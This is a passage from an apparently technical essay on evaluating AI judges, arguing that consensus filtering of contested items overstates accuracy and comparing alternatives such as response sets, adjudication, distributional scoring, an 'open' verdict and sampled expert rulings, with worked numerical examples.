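The correct answers in the 2023 bullet test are known, so its results can show how a consensus filter affects error rates. A test builder could have used the 280 or so examiners as the panel and kept only the bullets on which more than half of them gave the same answer. This filter would have removed the three hard bullets, on which no answer reached a majority, and kept the easy one. The false-positive rate would have fallen from 14.5 per cent on all four bullets to 0.4 per cent on the remaining one. This is an extreme example with only four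 bullets, and the panel is also the group being scored. But the correct answer for each removed bullet was elimination, and the score would have omitted every wrong identification of those bullets.

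## Contested items that may have no single right answer

The bullets in the 2023 test had known origins, so every answer the filter removed could be checked. Much of the work that AI judges assess has no known answers. If five people split over whether a comment is toxic because the word has no sharp boundary, defenders of filtering can say that neither verdict is a mistake. Deleting the comment would then hide no errors, and keeping it would only measure agreement with an arbitrary key. This undercuts premise 3, which says that the evaluator is less accurate on dropped items, because accuracy has no meaning where no answer is correct.

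The objection is right about some contested items and wrong about others. It depends on why the panel split.

### Three kinds of contested item

Some items have an answer that part of the panel missed. *FREA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judging whether proposed chemical reactions could work, describes a proposal whose answer some panelists could easily miss. The proposal lists a starting material and the coupling reagent HATU, and its stated product contains a 2-picolylamine group. The atoms balance because HATU supplies carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, so a chemist who only counts atoms would pass it. But one who checks where each fragment of the product comes from would notice that no listed ingredient contains picolylamine. The proposal fails because the benchmark requires it to list every substantive ingredient. If a panel split over an item like this and the builders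 dropped it, the hidden-abstention charge would fully apply. A good evaluator should answer such an item if it can and otherwise abstain.

Other items are defective. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a small test of how language models handle ambiguous instructions. One item gives two conflicting instructions about which colour word to output, then tells the model to follow "the previous instruction". Two models answered "BLUE" and a third answered "GREEN". Reynolds had expected the models to point out the ambiguity and labelled all three answers as capability failures. He later called this the weakest label in the study, because a model that picks one available reading has not shown that it lacks an ability. A panel asked to mark "BLUE" right or wrong would have little basis for either verdict.

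The charge of hidden abstention holds only in part for defective items. Test builders are right to leave these items out of an accuracy score, but a good evaluator should report the defect. One that confidently passes or fails the answer instead has made a mistake that the score omits. That mistake matters little if the builders garbled the item while preparing the test, but it matters more if users write similar instructions, because a deployed evaluator will keep encountering them.

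A third group of items has several reasonable answers. The comment "Only an idiot would vote for this budget" is toxic if any insult counts, but acceptable if only attacks on particular people count. If the instructions don't define "toxic", neither answer is an error, so the charge fails as a claim about accuracy. The judge can still mislead its user by presenting one answer as the only one. A good evaluator should mark the item as open and identify what the answer depends on.

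The mix of these items determines how far the objection reduces the overstatement. The evaluator in the earlier example is right on 56 of 70 retained items, or 80 per cent. Suppose that 12 of the 30 dropped items have an answer, 6 are defective and 12 are open. If the evaluator is right on half of the 12 with an answer, its accuracy on all answerable items is 62 out of 82, or 76 per cent. The filtered score is then about 4 points too high, compared with 9 when all 30 dropped items had an answer. But if the evaluator also gave a confident verdict on each of the other 18 items, and testers counted those verdicts as errors, it would be right on only 62 of 100 items. The objection therefore reduces the overstatement only if the evaluator is not expected to recognise defective or open items.

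Better instructions can make a contested item answerable. Chemists use "feasible" in at least four senses, including "recorded in a database" and "executable in a laboratory", so two of them could reasonably disagree about the same reaction. Yu and colleagues wrote a stricter definition, under which a reaction is feasible if the proposal is complete and some reasonable conditions would give a product that can be isolated. Their chemists applied this definition to 93 reactions with a recorded yield of zero and judged 79 of them feasible, because failure under one set of conditions does not rule out success under others.

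Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, also use a rule to settle a contested question about political neutrality. Many panels would disagree about whether an AI answer that argues for one side is neutral, so the paper's rule is that it counts as neutral if the user asked for that side.

New instructions may change people's verdicts more than an AI judge's. Reynolds cites a benchmark that gave AI judges modified definitions of safety. Applying those definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15 per cent of the judges' verdicts, but the judges changed only 5 per cent on average.

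### Why votes do not reveal the reason for a split

Suppose a panel splits three to two on a difficult proof, on the answer "BLUE" and on the comment about the budget. The majority may be right about the proof. It has no sound basis for a verdict on "BLUE", and its vote on the comment shows only which definition of toxicity is more popular in that panel.

Collecting more votes measures the split more precisely but does not explain it. A hundred labels can show that labelers divide about 60 to 40, but the minority may be careless, mistaken or reading the item differently. Reynolds cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which some disagreements about whether one sentence follows from another persisted after the researchers collected more ratings or supplied more context.

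Labellers may also fail to flag the items that divide them. The two FREA chemists could label a reaction "uncertain" if they could not decide. They did so once in 1,518 judgements, yet they disagreed on 168 of 759 reactions (22%). Under the protocol, they had to give a definite label if they leaned either way, which partly explains the low count. A difference in strictness explains little of the disagreement, because the first chemist was more lenient in 77 cases and the second in 90.

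A disagreement between labellers is more informative when the labelling rules or the item's wording are changed to see whether it persists. In Reynolds's proposed protocol, labellers first record their verdicts without having to agree. An adjudicator then traces each disagreement to one of four sources: a labelling error, missing or unequal context, a defect in the item, or a conflict in the criteria. If clarifying the labelling rules ends the disagreement, the item probably had an answer. If a paraphrase changes the verdict, the wording may be at fault.

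Reviewers sometimes disagree because a single question combines two. In Reynolds's test, one model refused to disclose a dummy secret but repeated it while explaining the refusal. Two reviewers could agree on both facts and still disagree about whether the response was safe. Asking separately whether the model refused and whether it revealed the secret would remove that disagreement.

Reynolds has not yet run this protocol with a panel. Reynolds wrote the items and also produced all the existing labels, which cover 54 outputs from three models. Discussion can also end a disagreement because one person gives in, so agreement after discussion does not prove that the item had one right answer.

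### Forced choices and acceptable answers

Some items have several reasonable answers, which Guerdan and colleagues call rating indeterminacy. They examine what happens when testers validate judges on such items. Rating indeterminacy differs from disagreement between people because one rater may consider two ratings correct. This can happen when the item lacks context or the instructions do not fully define the property that raters are judging.

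Most tests use forced choice, where each rater picks one answer. The alternative is a response set, where each rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. Suppose 50 per cent of raters think a comment can only be called toxic, 20 per cent think it can only be called not toxic, and 30 per cent think either answer is reasonable. If forced to choose, raters in the last group pick each answer half the time. Testers could then combine the ratings in four ways:

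| Type of reference label | What each rater gives | Reference for this comment |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | One answer | Toxic |
| Soft label | One answer | Toxic 65%, not toxic 35% |
| Hard response set | Every acceptable answer | Both answers, if acceptance by half the raters is enough |
| Soft response set | Every acceptable answer | Toxic acceptable to 80%, not toxic to 50% |

A judge that answers "not toxic" is wrong by the hard label and right by the hard response set.

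Testers who have only the forced choices cannot work out the response sets. The same 65 to 35 vote would result if no rater accepted both answers, or if 30 per cent accepted only "toxic" and the other 70 per cent accepted both and chose at random. "Not toxic" is acceptable to 35 per cent of raters in the first case and 70 per cent in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it tells raters what to choose when more than one answer seems right. Adding a "maybe" option fully specifies the task if the instructions reserve it for comments that could reasonably go either way.

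The lost information can make the wrong judge look best. Suppose 30 per cent of people accept only "toxic" as a label for a comment, 30 per cent accept only "not toxic", and 40 per cent accept either. If everyone in the last group says "not toxic" when forced to choose, the vote is 30 to 70. Testers then ask two AI judges about the comment many times. Judge A accepts one label, the other or both in the same proportions as people do, but it says "toxic" when forced to choose between two acceptable labels, so its forced choices are 70 to 30. Judge B never accepts both labels, but it says "toxic" 30 per cent of the time, which matches the human vote.

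Under forced choice, B matches people perfectly and A contradicts the majority. Suppose a platform wants to remove any comment that at least half of people would accept calling toxic. In the human response sets, that share is 70 per cent, so the platform should remove the comment. A's response sets also give 70 per cent, so a platform using A would correctly remove it. B's give 30 per cent, so a platform using B would wrongly keep it.

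Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals with eight commercial language models on eleven rating tasks, for properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each judge about each item ten times to estimate its forced choices and response sets. For each of several agreement measures, they selected the judge that agreed best with people, then checked how it performed at two practical jobs, deciding which AI outputs to suppress and estimating what share of outputs had a given property.

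On the toxicity task, the standard forced-choice method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight. When the researchers compared the judges with human response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's consistency with human decisions about what to suppress was 30 per cent worse. On a test of summary fluency, one measure based on soft labels selected a judge whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was off by an additional 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test of everyday inference, however, the same judge came first both on a standard agreement measure and on the practical task.

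Guerdan and colleagues constructed the human response sets in these comparisons, because the original datasets recorded only forced choices. They assumed a probability, β, that a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. If 40 per cent of people called a comment toxic, 46 per cent would accept that label at β = 0.1 and 58 per cent at β = 0.3. A platform that removes comments at 50 per cent would therefore remove this one only at the higher value of β.

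The researchers varied β over the range they measured in the judges (0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency task). People may fall outside that range, and β probably differs between items, although the study held it constant within each task. The results therefore show that forced choice can badly misrank judges, but they do not establish that Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity.

Consensus filtering can keep items that have more than one acceptable answer, because it measures agreement only on raters' forced choices. If every rater finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" acceptable for a comment but picks "not toxic" when forced to choose, the comment enters the gold set unanimously. A judge that answers "toxic" then loses a mark for an answer that every rater finds acceptable.

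### Adjudicating every contested item

The most familiar way to keep a contested item is to adjudicate it and then treat the ruling like any other answer key. The FREA chemists labelled 759 reactions separately and agreed on 591. They reviewed the other 168 against the written criterion and had settled 119 when the benchmark came out. Yu and colleagues excluded the remaining 49, which still await a ruling. The benchmark contains 751 of the original 800 reactions, including 41 that the chemists had settled while practising.

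Dropping every disagreement would have left 632 reactions and made the worst-case range for an evaluator's accuracy 21 points wide. Adjudication narrowed that range to 6 points, if one trusts the rulings.

The usual objection to a ruling is that it records one expert's view. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that joint review by two chemists does not eliminate errors or establish that other experts would agree. *Whose Gold?* (2026) measures AI judges against different populations of annotators and reports large disagreements between them on individual items, which small leaderboards can hide.

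The doubt is greater when reviewers know an item is open and rule on it anyway. In Goldfarb and colleagues' method for calibrating AI judges, a senior expert rules when two experts disagree. Some disagreements reflect what they call "reasonable pluralism", where well-informed people differ at a deep level. In those cases, a larger group considers the item and decides by majority vote if it can't agree. Their judge of political neutrality reached an F1 score of 0.86 against labels adjudicated by a senior expert. On open questions, such a score measures how well a judge reproduces the ruling, and another panel might have ruled differently. Goldfarb and colleagues accept both points and plan to label ambiguity instead of resolving it.

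Wrong rulings have little effect on the overall score, because the 119 adjudicated reactions make up only 16 per cent of FREA. If a tenth of those rulings were wrong, about 12 keys would be wrong, and an evaluator's overall accuracy could shift by at most 1.6 points. Its accuracy on the adjudicated reactions alone could shift by 10 points, so measuring how it handles contested items requires more reliable rulings than measuring its overall accuracy.

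Reviewers should also rule on each contested item before they see the evaluator's verdicts, since they might otherwise adjust the answer key to match. After seeing the models' answers to the "previous instruction" item, Reynolds declined to change its key and left the decision to reviewers who will not have seen those answers.

### Scoring against a distribution or a set

Testers can keep the panel's votes as a reference distribution instead of choosing a winning answer. They ask the evaluator for a probability for each answer and penalise its distance from the votes, for example by adding up the squared differences. An evaluator therefore scores better when its probabilities reflect the panel's disagreement. If the panel divides 60 to 40, an evaluator that gives those same probabilities scores 0, which is perfect. One that gives 95 per cent to the majority answer and 5 per cent to the other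 scores 2 × 0.35², or about 0.25.

The rule works badly when the panel is wrong. Suppose three of five mathematicians pass a flawed proof. A judge that copies their 60 to 40 split gets a perfect score, while a judge that is certain the proof is flawed gets a penalty of 2 × 0.6², or 0.72. Small panels also give poor estimates of opinion. If the population divides evenly, a panel of five will split four to one or wider 37.5 per cent of the time.

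When testers have only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues still recommend using distributions rather than single labels. The best measure they found was a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up h × log(h/j) over the possible answers, where h is the human share for an answer and j is the judge's. It penalises a judge heavily for almost ruling out an answer that many people chose. Selecting judges with this measure worked nearly as well as using their response-set measure until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

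Testers can also list the acceptable answers and mark a verdict as correct if it is on the list. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates factual questions with one answer, questions with several and ambiguous questions, and uses different marking instructions for each. A model that gives only one of several correct answers is not penalised for omitting the rest. An AI judge following these instructions agreed with one human annotator on 98.0 per cent of answers to single-answer questions, 99.3 per cent for multiple-answer questions and 100 per cent for ambiguous ones.

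An acceptable-answer set works best when there are many possible answers and only a few are reasonable. If five experts split between steps 2 and 4 of a solution because either could count as the first error, a judge that names step 7 is still wrong. On a yes-or-no item, a set that contains both answers gives every judge full marks, even one that rules out the other answer.

Someone also has to decide how many raters must accept an answer before it counts as acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues avoid this cut-off by using soft response sets, which record the share of raters who would accept each answer, and summing the squared differences from the judge's acceptance rates. For the comment that 80 per cent would accept as toxic and 50 per cent as not toxic, a judge that accepts only "toxic" scores 0.2² + 0.5², or 0.29, and a judge with the same acceptance rates as people scores 0. Raters need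 more effort to do this because they must consider every option. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was enough to select judges almost as well as full response sets did.

### An "open" verdict

None of these rules requires the evaluator to report that an item has no single answer, but testers can let it do so by offering "open" as a choice. Unlike "I don't know", which is an abstention that describes the evaluator's own limits, "open" is a verdict on the item and can be wrong. For example, an evaluator that marks a solvable maths problem as open has made an error. Testers should therefore offer "open", "defective" and "no verdict" as separate choices and score the first two against reviewers' rulings.

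As with abstention, an evaluator can overuse "open" if it is never penalised for doing so. Suppose a wrong answer on an item with a key costs 1, marking such an item as open costs 0.5, and giving a definite answer to a truly open item also costs 0.5. A judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an item is open, and that its best answer is 80 per cent likely to be right if the item has a key. Its expected losses are

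answer: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29

mark as open: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

It should answer. If the chance that the item is open rises to 40 per cent, the loss becomes 0.32 for answering and 0.30 for marking the item as open, so it should mark the item as open.

Judges may also underuse an "open" category, and plain accuracy can hide this. Reynolds compared three AI judges that could rate a model's output as a success, a partial success or a failure. When the judges could see the expected behaviour, the one that agreed most with Reynolds's labels matched them on 77.8 per cent of 54 outputs, but it never chose "partial", which Reynolds had assigned to eleven of them. A judge could ignore an "open" category in the same way and still look accurate if few items belonged in it, although a partial success is not the same as an open question. Testers should therefore report what share of the open items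 the judge recognised and what share of its "open" verdicts were correct.

This works only if reviewers agree on which items are open, and they may disagree about that too. When reviewers cannot stably resolve items, Reynolds's design keeps them as "diagnostic-ambiguity cases" instead of discarding them by default. The design also preserves the reasons for the disagreement, but testers still need a scoring rule to tell whether an evaluator handled these items well.

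### Separate scores

Testers can also publish separate scores for agreed and contested items, so that readers who distrust the contested keys can ignore the second score. Reynolds's test contains pairs of related prompts, and a model completes a pair if it handles both prompts correctly. The three models completed 12 of 24 pairs in total, or 50 per cent. Without the pair that contains the disputed "previous instruction" item, they completed 12 of 21, or 57 per cent. Both figures are in the paper, so readers can see how much that pair affects the score.

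*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* does part of this. It reports its judge's agreement with one expert on 320 responses separately from the figures for items where two experts agreed.

A separate score for contested items still needs answer keys, and it usually rests on few items. With FREA's 119 adjudicated reactions, an accuracy near 70 per cent would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Without keys, testers can still publish how often the evaluator gave a definite verdict on contested items, reported a defect or changed its answer when asked again. These figures would not show which verdicts were right, but they would distinguish an evaluator that flags most contested items from one that gives a definite verdict on all of them.

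### Adjudicating a random sample

If adjudicating every dropped item would cost too much, testers can use a random sample to measure the evaluator's errors on contested items, as they can for reviewers' errors. Suppose consensus filtering removed 300 of 1,000 items, and the evaluator is right on 80 per cent of the 700 that remain. Testers draw 50 of the 300 at random, and senior experts rule on them without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. They find that the evaluator is right on 30 of the 50.

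Its estimated accuracy on the dropped items is 30/50, or 60 per cent. The usual approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14

or about 46 to 74 per cent. The estimate for all 1,000 items is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%

The dropped items make up only 30 per cent of the total, so the margin shrinks to 0.3 × 14, or about 4 points. Full accuracy is therefore probably between 70 and 78 per cent, compared with a worst-case range of 56 to 86 per cent without any rulings. At half an hour per item, one expert would need 25 hours for the sample, compared with 150 hours for all 300 items. A sample of 100 would take 50 hours and reduce the margin to about 3 points.

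The sample also shows what kinds of items the filter removed. Suppose the experts decide that 8 of the 50 have no single right answer. The evaluator is then right on 30 of the other 42, or 71 per cent. At the same rates, about 252 of the 300 dropped items have a single right answer, and the evaluator is right on about 180 of them. Adding the 560 retained items it got right gives about 740 of 952, or 78 per cent, so the filtered score of 80 per cent would be only about 2 points too high. Testers would report separately how often the evaluator recognised that the 8 items had no single right answer.

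The experts must see a random selection of the items. The 119 reactions that the FREA chemists settled would be a reliable guide to the remaining 49 only if the chemists had worked in random order. If they settled the clearest disagreements first, an evaluator could do well on the 119 and much worse on the rest.

The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistaken rulings. If all 50 items had yes-or-no answers and a fifth of the rulings were wrong, independently of the evaluator's own errors, a measured accuracy of 60 per cent would correspond to a true accuracy of about 67 per cent. Testers can check how much the result depends on one expert's view by having two experts rule separately on the same sample. Suppose the experts agree on 40 of the 50 items, and the evaluator is right on 26 of those. Depending on how the other ten are settled, its accuracy is between 52 and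 72 per cent on the sample, and between about 72 and 78 per cent on all 1,000 items before allowing for sampling error.
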